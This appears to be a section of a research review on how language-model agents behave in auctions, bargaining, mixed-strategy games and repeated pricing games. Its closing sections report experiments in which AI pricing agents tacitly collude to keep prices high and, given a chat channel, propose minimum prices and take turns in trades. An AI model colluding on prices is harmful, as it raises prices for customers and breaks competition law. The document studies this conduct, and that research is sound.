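*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes in supply-chain bargaining, where each side has private information. Economically irrational agreements made up 5.4% of the total for Qwen3-14B, 1.7% for Qwen3-32B and none for the much larger Qwen3-Max. The trend is plausible, but the 32B model had 240 negotiations, so 1.7% is only about four deals. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen3-Max's exact size, and its training may also differ from that of the smaller models.

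The effect of size on a decision can differ between model families. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports how much models gave to a shared fund. In the Qwen3 family, final contributions fell from everything at 4B and 8B to half at 14B and nothing at 32B. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48% at 7B to 79% at 14B.

The effect of size can also depend on thinking. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), an 8B model played close to equilibrium when it answered directly, while three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters kept cooperating. When the larger models wrote out their reasoning, the 70B Llama model played almost exactly at equilibrium, and the other two moved towards it less consistently. The role of size is uncertain because the comparison included only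 one small model. Still, a test that allowed only direct answers would have made the larger models seem worse at equilibrium play whether or not they reasoned first.

### More thinking in a repeated auction

Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark, Bazaar, is much closer to a real market than a menu with known chances of winning. A language model competes with three simple programs to sell to 24 customers over about 80 rounds. In each round it offers every customer a product with three attributes, each at one of five levels, and sets a price. Each customer picks the offer worth the most to them after subtracting the price. The model doesn't know what customers value, and half of the customers change their preferences without notice halfway through.

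The score is the model's profit divided by the most it could have made if it had known every customer's preferences and every rival offer. No real seller has that information, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that a rational seller would have earned three times as much.

| Model and setting | Score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | 0.025 ± 0.020 | $266 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.089 ± 0.036 | $821 |
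| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.225 ± 0.025 | $1,936 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off, high effort | 0.295 ± 0.049 | $2,769 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking on, medium effort | 0.274 ± 0.040 | $2,570 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking on, extra-high effort | 0.321 ± 0.044 | $2,976 |

GPT-5.4 earned about seven times as much at high reasoning effort as with none. With none, it earned far less than Thompson sampling, a simple learning rule that earned $1,426. At high effort, it earned more than that rule.

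For Opus 4.6, the evidence that thinking helped is weak. The difference between 0.321 and 0.295 is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and Ahmed and colleagues' own tests could not distinguish the two scores. The comparison also raises effort from high to extra-high at the same time as it turns thinking on. With thinking on at medium effort, the score was lower than with thinking off. With thinking on at high effort, the same effort used without thinking, the score was 0.287 in three runs.

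Opus still reasoned with thinking off, because the benchmark required every model to write out its reasoning each round and keep notes for later. Extra hidden thinking may add little for a model that already reasons well in its visible answer, though GPT-5.4 wrote the same kinds of notes and still needed the extra thinking.

More thinking mainly helped GPT-5.4 win customers by finding offers they wanted. The profit it missed by losing winnable auctions fell from $7,703 to $1,570, while the profit it missed by undercharging the customers it won rose from $3,054 to $5,058. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a change from a "Loser" to an "Underpricer". But its pricing also improved, though much less. It won about twice as many auctions, so the amount it undercharged per sale fell from roughly $4.45 to $3.50.

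### Training on economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested a model before and after extra training in economics. To make the trained model, Recon, they started with a 7B reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on examples of R1's reasoning. They first used supervised training to teach it to imitate 868 correct solutions by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct, properly formatted answers to 1,800 multiple-choice problems.

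They then had each version play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often the outcome was an equilibrium. The first column shows Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model without reasoning training.

| Game | Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 50% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
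| Battle of the Sexes | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Wait-Go | 15% | 25% | 70% | 65% |
| Duopolistic competition | 15% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Escalation | 15% | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Monopoly | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Hot-Cold | 5% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Draco | 40% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Trigame | 5% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 35% | 59% | 63% | 69% |

Players move simultaneously in the first five games and take turns in the last five. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a "transferable equilibrium prior", a tendency towards equilibrium that carries over to games it was not trained on.

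Both stages together probably improved play in these games. The number of equilibria rose from 118 to 137 out of 200, about 2.6 standard errors if the plays were independent. Reinforcement learning alone added 12 equilibria, but that gain is only about 1.7 standard errors and could plausibly be chance.

The equilibrium rate rose in seven of the ten games, which is consistent with a general tendency, but in four of those it rose by only one or two plays out of 20. Wait-Go and Hot-Cold together account for 14 of the net gain of 19 equilibria. All of Wait-Go's gain came in the supervised stage, and its rate fell slightly after reinforcement learning. The rate also fell in Trigame, and it stayed between 5% and 15% throughout in duopolistic competition, the game most like a market.

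The model's training had also covered some of these skills. It included 250 problems on backward induction, which means solving a turn-taking game by starting from the last move, and 100 on finding equilibria in simultaneous games. The model applied what it had learned from multiple-choice questions to actual play, which is useful but much narrower than learning a general principle of rationality.

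The equilibrium rate is an imperfect measure of rationality. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places, and meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Two rational players with no way to agree on a place will often miss each other.

The largest difference in the table is between Qwen2.5-7B and the starting model, and it comes almost entirely from the turn-taking games, where the average rises from 32% to 79%. In simultaneous games it rises only from 37% to 39%. Reasoning training may help most when a player can find the answer by following a fixed series of steps. However, DeepSeek built its model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison.

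Zhou and colleagues also had the models play against GPT-4o-mini, including in a sealed-bid auction. Qwen2.5-7B won 3 of 10 auctions, the starting model won 4, and each of the two trained versions won 5. Ten auctions are far too few to detect an effect of this size.

### Reinforcement learning in markets

No published study appears to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning on standard first-price or second-price auctions and then measured how far its bids moved towards what theory predicts. *LBM* (2026) comes closest, fine-tuning a language model to manage advertisers' bids. It uses recorded data because trial and error in live auctions would be risky. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language models compete for work through auctions, but reinforcement learning trains only a small separate network that sets their bids. In its second-price auctions,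 the system imposes truthful bidding.

Researchers have trained language models directly in bargaining and pricing, and the results depend heavily on what the training rewards. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over a single item. Supervised training roughly doubled the share of the gains that the models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals, but the models lost some of the gains. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price, so the models learned to close deals.

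*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning in a pricing game between two firms. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13% of the equilibrium profit. After 50 rounds of training against copies of itself, its prices were close to equilibrium.

The model trained with reinforcement learning had reached near-equilibrium prices by simply adding about half a unit to its cost, and the equilibrium markup happened to be 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the equilibrium markup also rose tenfold, but the model still added half a unit. It also ignored its rival's prices. Testing only at the original scale would have suggested that reinforcement learning had taught the model to play the equilibrium.

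The training opponent also mattered. Against a rival that copied its last price, the same model learned to keep prices at the monopoly level because cutting them was no longer profitable. Reinforcement learning moved the model towards whatever price was profitable against its opponent, which was the equilibrium price against the earlier rival and the much higher monopoly price against this one.

In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a more general skill. They rewarded a language model for its total profit from selling several products to several buyers with a limited number of messages. The trained seller equalled or beat models with around a trillion parameters, both in profit and in matching products to buyers, and it still did well with price ranges and market structures that were not in its training. The product data came from 6,500 real marketplace listings,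 and this variety may have made a fixed markup less rewarding than in Tran and Yu's single market.

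## Randomising and forecasting other players

In the auctions and matching procedures described so far, a participant with given preferences could work out one best bid or ranking and submit it every time. In some other mechanisms, a rival who can predict a bid can beat it, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random among several actions with fixed probabilities. Other mechanisms mainly reward predicting accurately what rivals will do when they don't play the equilibrium.

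### Why players sometimes have to randomise

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid, like firms that all spend money lobbying for the same contract. Suppose two bidders both know the prize is worth $100 to each of them. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If one bidder always bids $60, the other will bid $61, and the first would then do better to bid $62 or nothing.

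In equilibrium, each bidder draws a bid at random, with every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. A bid of *b* dollars then wins with probability *b*/100, so its expected profit is 100 × *b*/100 − *b*, which is zero. No amount is better than any other, so neither bidder gains by changing. But if one bidder favoured certain amounts, the other could exploit that.

Matching pennies is a simpler game of the same kind. In the version below, from a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match.

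| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row always played Top, Column would always play Right, and Row would then switch to Bottom. The players would stop switching only when each randomised in a way that left the other indifferent between actions. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left.

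- Top earns Row 80*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 70*q*.
- Bottom earns Row 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 10*q*.

These are equal when *q* is 1/8. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Left earns Column 20 − 10*p* and Right earns 10 + 10*p*, which are equal when *p* is 1/2. In equilibrium, Row earns $18.75 on average and Column earns $15.

Each player's mix therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's large prize falls from $80 to $40, Column should play Left a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, while Row should still play Top half the time. People find this hard to accept, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects in Row's position played Top when the prize was largest.

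### How models play matching pennies

*Do Language Models Mix?* reports how three commercial models and three open-weight ones (which anyone can download) played this game. The models made each choice in a new conversation. The prompt didn't mention the equilibrium or tell the model to randomise. Each prompt had 12 versions, which varied the names and order of the actions to expose any preference for a letter or a position. The table covers the game with the largest prize.

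| Model | Top, immediate answer | Top, with reasoning | Left, immediate answer | Left, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.2% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.4% | 96.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 95.0% | not run | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | not run | 97.5% | not run | 23.1% |
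| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not run | 98.9% | not run | 0.0% |

As Row, every model that reasoned went for its own large prize, as people do. As Column, all except Nemotron responded to Row's incentives, playing Left less often when Row's prize rose from $20 to $40. When the prize doubled again to $80, only Luna's share of Left fell noticeably, although the equilibrium share halves.

Reasoning moved the open-weight models closer to equilibrium as Column and further from it as Row. Nemotron's immediate answers as Row largely reflected a bias towards certain letters, although they look close to a fair coin flip. It chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

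In a sample of 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, 45 stated the correct equilibrium mix, but all 48 then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Haiku's share of Left is close to equilibrium because its replies split between two arguments. In some, it chose Right because that action has the larger weight in the equilibrium mix. In others, it treated the two actions as tied and chose Left because it gave the players more in total. Gemini sometimes recognised the experiment and named Goeree or Holt, but still almost always played Top for the largest prize.

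Picking one action instead of randomising can be the right choice in a game played once. Top is better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than an eighth of the time. Four of the six models play Left that often as Column, so Top is their best reply to a copy of themselves. Gemini is inconsistent, because as Row it predicts that Column will play Left fairly often, but as Column it always plays Right. Against a copy of itself, it would earn $10 with Top and $20 with Bottom.

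### What a random-number tool changes

A model can fail to randomise correctly because it chooses the wrong proportions or because it can't carry out the right ones. The same experiment tested the second problem alone by having models pick one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning, Haiku and Gemini always picked the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 expected from the stated probabilities. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

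Raising the temperature didn't make the models randomise in the right proportions. The experiment varied temperature only for immediate answers from the open-weight models, and higher settings pushed their choices towards 50% whatever the right proportion was. With the largest prize, Gemma's share of Left choices rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the correct 12.5%.

Models behaved differently when they were shown their earlier choices. Gemma was told to choose each letter half the time, and all 48 of its ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A rival who had seen the first nine choices in a sequence could have predicted the tenth with certainty.

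A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 cut the models' average errors from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. In matching pennies, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and some rarely did. The first three columns below cover the largest prize.

| Model | Row decisions using the tool | Top, with tool | Left, with tool | Rival's gain without tool | Rival's gain with tool |
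|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

The rival's gain is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn after studying half of a model's replies to the same prompt, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nemotron used the tool almost as often as Haiku but chose the wrong proportions when playing Column.

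A rival can exploit a user's agent without having met it before. If the rival knows which model the agent runs on and roughly how the user prompted it, they can query the same model many times and count the answers. A user who already knows the right proportions is therefore safer stating them and supplying a randomising tool than leaving both to the model.

### Near-perfect play in unfamiliar card games

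*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new games rather than textbook ones like matching pennies. It used a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one of these games, players receive three cards each from a deck of eight and bet in up to two rounds. Between rounds, they may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip.

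Equilibria were calculated for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models then played against the equilibrium strategy from both seats. The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

Shadarevian and colleagues also scored more than 66,000 decisions by regret. Regret is the number of chips a decision gives up compared with the best available action, assuming both players follow the equilibrium afterwards. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. In the hardest third of the games, its rate was at least 98.6%, while most other leading models fell to between 87% and 95%. Only two games in that third were small enough to score, so these results mostly describe easier games.

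Neither measure tests whether a model randomises properly. When the equilibrium calls for randomising among several actions, each of them earns the same against an opponent playing the equilibrium, so a model that always picks one of those actions has zero regret and still breaks even.

To measure mixing directly, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at such points. Astra changed its answer at only 9% of them. After allowing for chance, it would have had to switch an average of 19% of its choices to another action to match the equilibrium mix, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3 70B and 7% for GPT-5.4. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that no model matches the equilibrium mix, but GPT-5.4's plausible range runs from 0% to 15%, so these data don't rule out a match for that model.

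Players lost little by being predictable in these games. A rival who exploited their predictability at the mixing points would gain about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra and 0.13 from the weakest models. One likely reason is that players hold private cards, so even a player who follows a fixed rule acts differently from deal to deal, and the rival can't see why. Private values have the same effect in a first-price auction, where a bidder who always offers two thirds of her value is unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know that value. Deliberate randomising matters most when rivals know nearly everything about each other, as in the all-pay auction with known values.

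### Whether size alone adds strategic depth

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for the equilibrium proportions in games shown only as unlabelled tables of payoffs. The model had been perfect on named textbook games. The researchers used a generous standard for success, accepting the best of four answers if the two players' combined gain from deviating was less than a fifth of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs.

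| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Untrained, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not run |
| Always playing the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Model trained on correct answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

The untrained model did worse than a rule that never randomises, so its success on named games came largely from recall. Imitation and reinforcement learning used only 2×2 and 3×3 games, yet both also improved play in larger ones. Earlier results for training on economics problems were similar. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for getting close to equilibrium without revealing the answer. It was less reliable than imitation, with three training runs reaching 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 games.

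These results can't show the effect of model size. Nie and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen3-32B, which succeeded in about 1% of games, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat better evidence, from behavioural tests, that size is not enough. Of the 22 models tested, o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed the deepest strategic reasoning. All three are reasoning models, and o3-mini was sold as a small one. But longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

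In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, Gemma 4 31B finished 2.6 chips per game ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters but is much older. The researchers also ran four model families at low and high reasoning effort on identical deals. Every family won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant, and it came from three games. Reasoning probably helps, but this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much.

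Nie and colleagues' finding about recall doesn't extend to the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra chose an equilibrium action almost every time in newly generated games, whose answers it could not have memorised.

### Forecasting rivals who make mistakes

As in common-value auctions, a player who follows the equilibrium can lose when the others don't. In a well-known guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium guess is 0. If the average is 30, the winning guess is close to 20, and anyone who guessed 0 loses because they expected the others to play the equilibrium too.

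With only two players, neither needs to forecast the other's guess, because two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, which makes 0 a dominant strategy. So a good player has to work out from the rules whether a forecast is needed. Weaker models in the second-price auctions got this wrong when a prompt asked them about their rivals.

One of Shadarevian and colleagues' games shows how a strong model can lose by playing the equilibrium. The game uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The equilibrium is to bet with the king and to bluff with the jack 9 times out of 13. Astra derived this strategy and bluffed against Llama, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Although it ranked first overall, Astra finished 0.95 chips below the average model in this game. That gap could be due to chance, but the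 models' written reasoning makes the cause clear.

Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against opponents whose strategies were complete computer programs. Some players saw the program in their prompt and others didn't. The table gives results for five solved games on a scale where 0 is the worst possible reply to the program and 1 is the best.

| Model | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
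|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models replied almost perfectly once they knew the opponent's strategy, so their weakness was in forecasting it. Knowing the strategy did not help Llama in these games. The hidden condition was hard for any player, since each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

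Repeated play against a predictable opponent is a fairer test. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns extra for beating scissors, so the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the others a quarter each. Six models and a group of people faced two simple programs:

- Program A repeats its action after a win. After a loss, it switches to whatever beats the action it just played.
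- Program B repeats its action after a loss. After a win, it switches to whatever loses to the action it just played.

The table shows how many points each player finished ahead of the program.

| Player | Against program A | Against program B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 24.0 | −8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 (reasoning) | 18.0 | 13.3 |
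| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 15.3 | −52.7 |

Someone who ignored the program and randomised in equilibrium proportions would break even on average. Five of the six models lost points on average against program B, which people beat easily. The reasoning model did better in four of the six comparisons within a company, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the worst result of all. The averages are all in thirds of a point, which suggests only three matches each. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well recognise such patterns.

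### The argument that repeated play leads to equilibrium

Players who meet many times could learn to forecast one another. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain assumptions they eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, without any special training.

- For at least one player, openly committing to some single action pays at least as much as the lowest payoff to which the others could hold that player.
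- Each player starts with a finite list of strategies the opponent might be using, and the true one is on it.
- Play eventually reveals which strategy on the list is the true one, or narrows it down to strategies that call for the same reply.
- Each player repeatedly draws a strategy from the list according to its current beliefs and plays the best reply to it over the rest of the game.

The first assumption rules out matching pennies. Row earns $10 by committing to either action, but Column can't hold Row's payoff below $18.75. Column likewise earns $10 by committing, but Row can't hold Column's payoff below $15. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the failures to randomise described above. It does cover the all-pay auction, because a bidder who commits to bidding nothing earns zero, which is also the lowest payoff a rival can hold them to.

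The second assumption is demanding because the opponent is learning too, so the list has to include the opponent's entire rule for learning and responding. The assumption is plausible when a designer supplies a short list of simple strategies, but much less so when companies deploy different models that have no information about one another. The theorem also doesn't specify how many rounds "eventually" takes.

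Kang tested one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, against a copy of itself in five repeated games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds each. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium. The last two columns count only one cooperative pattern, which the prompt described and told the model to expect from its opponent.

| Procedure | Any equilibrium action | Cooperative pattern | Cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown |
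|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, reasoning off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Predict the next move, then reply | 100% | 0% | 0% to 15% |
| Pick the opponent's strategy from a list, then simulate replies | 100% | 99.5% to 100% | 73% to 79% |

The experiments support the claim that looking one move ahead is enough to reach some equilibrium but not to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models, because no condition let the model plan with its own extended reasoning. In the successful procedure, the language model only picked a strategy from the list, and a separate program simulated the possible replies and chose the best. The experiments therefore don't show whether reasoning training could replace that program.

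Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach, and repeated games usually have many. In one of Kang's games, two firms take turns offering promotions and punish any departure with a price war. This is an equilibrium, but customers might prefer one in which both firms always offer promotions.

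## Price-fixing among bidders and sellers

In the experiments described so far, participants acted alone. Bidders can also gain by colluding to keep prices down, and sellers by colluding to keep them up. Better reasoning could make collusion more common by helping models recognize its benefits, or less stable by helping them see what they could gain from cheating their partners.

### Bidding rings

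A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other. Rings can form even in a strategy-proof auction, because strategy-proofness only ensures that no bidder can gain by lying on their own.

Suppose a second-price auction has only two bidders, who value the item at $45 and $40. If the second bidder bids nothing, the first wins for free instead of paying $40. She can then pay her partner $20 for staying out, which leaves her with a gain of $25 instead of $5.

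The second-price rule also discourages ring members from breaking the deal. The first bidder still bids $45, since her own bid doesn't set her price, so a partner who broke the deal would have to pay $45 to win something worth $40 to him. In a first-price auction, she benefits from the ring only if she bids low. But if she bids $1, her partner can bid $2 and earn $38, more than his $20 share.

Bidders who can't pay each other can collude by taking turns winning. Suppose two bidders meet in many second-price auctions, and their values are drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $60 each time. Honest bidding earns each of them $10 per auction on average. If they instead alternate, with one bidding $60 and the other $0, each earns $15 on average and the seller's revenue falls from an average of $20 to zero. Neither gains by competing out of turn, because winning would cost $60, the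 most the item could be worth to either of them.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high without ever communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market that shows how this works. Two sellers with costs of $1 per unit set prices at the same time, and each one's sales are

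100 × *A* ÷ (*A* + *B* + 1)

where *A* is *e* to the power 4 × (2 − own price) and *B* is the same expression with the rival's price. Customers favour the cheaper product, but some stay with the dearer one and some buy neither. The last row of the table follows from this formula.

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the equilibrium of a single round | $22.29 each |
| Both charge $1.92, as a monopolist owning both firms would | $33.75 each |
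| One cuts to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 | $41.17 and $20.04 |

In a single round, each seller would undercut a rival who charged $1.92. In a repeated game, the rival can respond. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse a strategy called grim trigger, in which a seller charges the high price until someone departs from it and the competitive price for ever after. Let *δ* be the value a seller places on a dollar of profit in the next round, compared with a dollar now. A price cut gains $7.42 once and then costs $11.46 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if

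*δ* ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) ÷ (41.17 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

Both sellers have to be this patient, and each has to see the other's prices to punish a price cut. Charging $1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows that rational sellers can collude but doesn't predict that they will.

### How GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 set prices

Fish and colleagues used a language model to set each firm's price. Each round, the model received its costs, the notes it had written in the previous round, and a record of prices and its own sales for up to 100 past rounds. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit. They didn't give it the demand formula, let it message its rival or suggest that it collude.

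GPT-4 played 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. One included a note that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. With this prompt, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other prompt instead included an instruction not to do anything that undermined profitability. With it, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

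Fish and colleagues also tried a version of the undercutting prompt in which they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, because it lowers the discount factor *δ*. The average price was $1.685, almost the same as with the original undercutting prompt.

To test whether worry about price wars kept prices high, researchers rewound the markets to earlier rounds and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Replacing the notes with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. Both changes erased the model's other notes, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

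GPT-4 seems to punish price cuts too mildly for its high prices to be rational. Under the profitability prompt, it responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. Because its prices changed slowly, a lasting cut of that size would eventually lead it to cut by about 2 cents. At that rate, a seller who moved from $1.92 to $1.66 and stayed there would soon face a rival charging about $1.87. By the demand formula, that seller would earn about $39 a round, well above the $33.75 it would earn by keeping its price high.

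This estimate is based on ordinary price movements, and GPT-4 might have reacted more sharply to a large cut. But when one seller had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the second charged less and earned more. A better reasoner might therefore have gained by breaking this collusion.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It charged an average price of $1.79, still far above the competitive price, and earned an average profit of $27.19, less than GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt. The GPT-5.2 test also used a newer way of storing notes, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

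GPT-4 also bid in repeated first-price auctions between two bidders who valued the item equally. Theory predicts that each bids the full value, because a rival can beat any lower bid by a cent. Bidders told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 11.5% of the value per auction. Those told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6%. Perfect colluders would both bid nothing, win half the time and earn 50% on average, so even the first pair fell far short of full collusion.

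### Unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran similar pricing games with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and with GPT-5-mini. They made some sellers patient by asking for long-run profit and others short-sighted by asking only for immediate profit. The table shows prices relative to the competitive price, averaged over ten runs per condition for the DeepSeek model and five for GPT-5-mini.

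| Sellers | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Two patient, told not to collude | not run | −29% |

Differences between sellers weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, though GPT-5-mini kept most of its markup. More competition also eventually reduced collusion. With the DeepSeek model, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

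A difference in size had almost no effect on prices. When the 32B model faced a 14B version, prices settled 21% above the competitive level, but they took an average of 458 rounds to get there instead of 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady and wrote 97 times about avoiding price wars, while the smaller one experimented and then began to follow. After the smaller model settled at $1.80 to $1.85, the larger one cut its price slightly, to $1.75.

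Under Fish and colleagues' demand formula, the larger model earns about $34 a round by charging $1.75 and the smaller one earns about $30 by charging $1.80, compared with about $22 each under competition. The larger model therefore gained more from the collusion without ending it. This doesn't show that larger models collude more, because the comparison included only one pair of models of unequal size, and both had reasoning training.

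The GPT-5-mini sellers probably gained little from their 57% markup, although a markup that high looks like very successful collusion. Their average price was $2.31, well above the $1.92 a profit-maximizing monopolist would charge, so customers would have been better off under such a monopolist. If demand was the same as in Fish and colleagues' market, as the identical competitive price suggests, each seller earned about $24 a round, only slightly more than under competition.

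GPT-5-mini's short-sighted pairs did much worse, charging about $1.05 and earning roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. The model may have recalled the textbook equilibrium for two firms selling identical products, which is to price at cost, even though these products differed. Claude Sonnet 5 also seems to have recalled the wrong textbook case in the reworded second-price auction.

An instruction not to collude stopped the collusion but lowered the patient pair's average price from $2.31 to $1.04, again close to cost and far below the competitive level. When only one seller could see the other's past prices, the same instruction brought prices to within 2% of the competitive level. A firm has little reason to add an instruction that could cost it nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether a firm had added it.

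### Thirteen models with a chat channel

Models that can message each other don't need to signal through prices. The online post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices at the same time. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. When the market matched a bid with an ask, it set the price at their midpoint.

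The prompt told each model to maximise its total profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest a use for them. Sellers often used messages to propose minimum prices or to take turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 read each game's logs and gave the models "illegality scores" out of 10 for anti-competitive conduct. The table shows how often each model scored 7 or more.

| Model | Reasoning | Games with a score of 7 or more |
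|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 71% |
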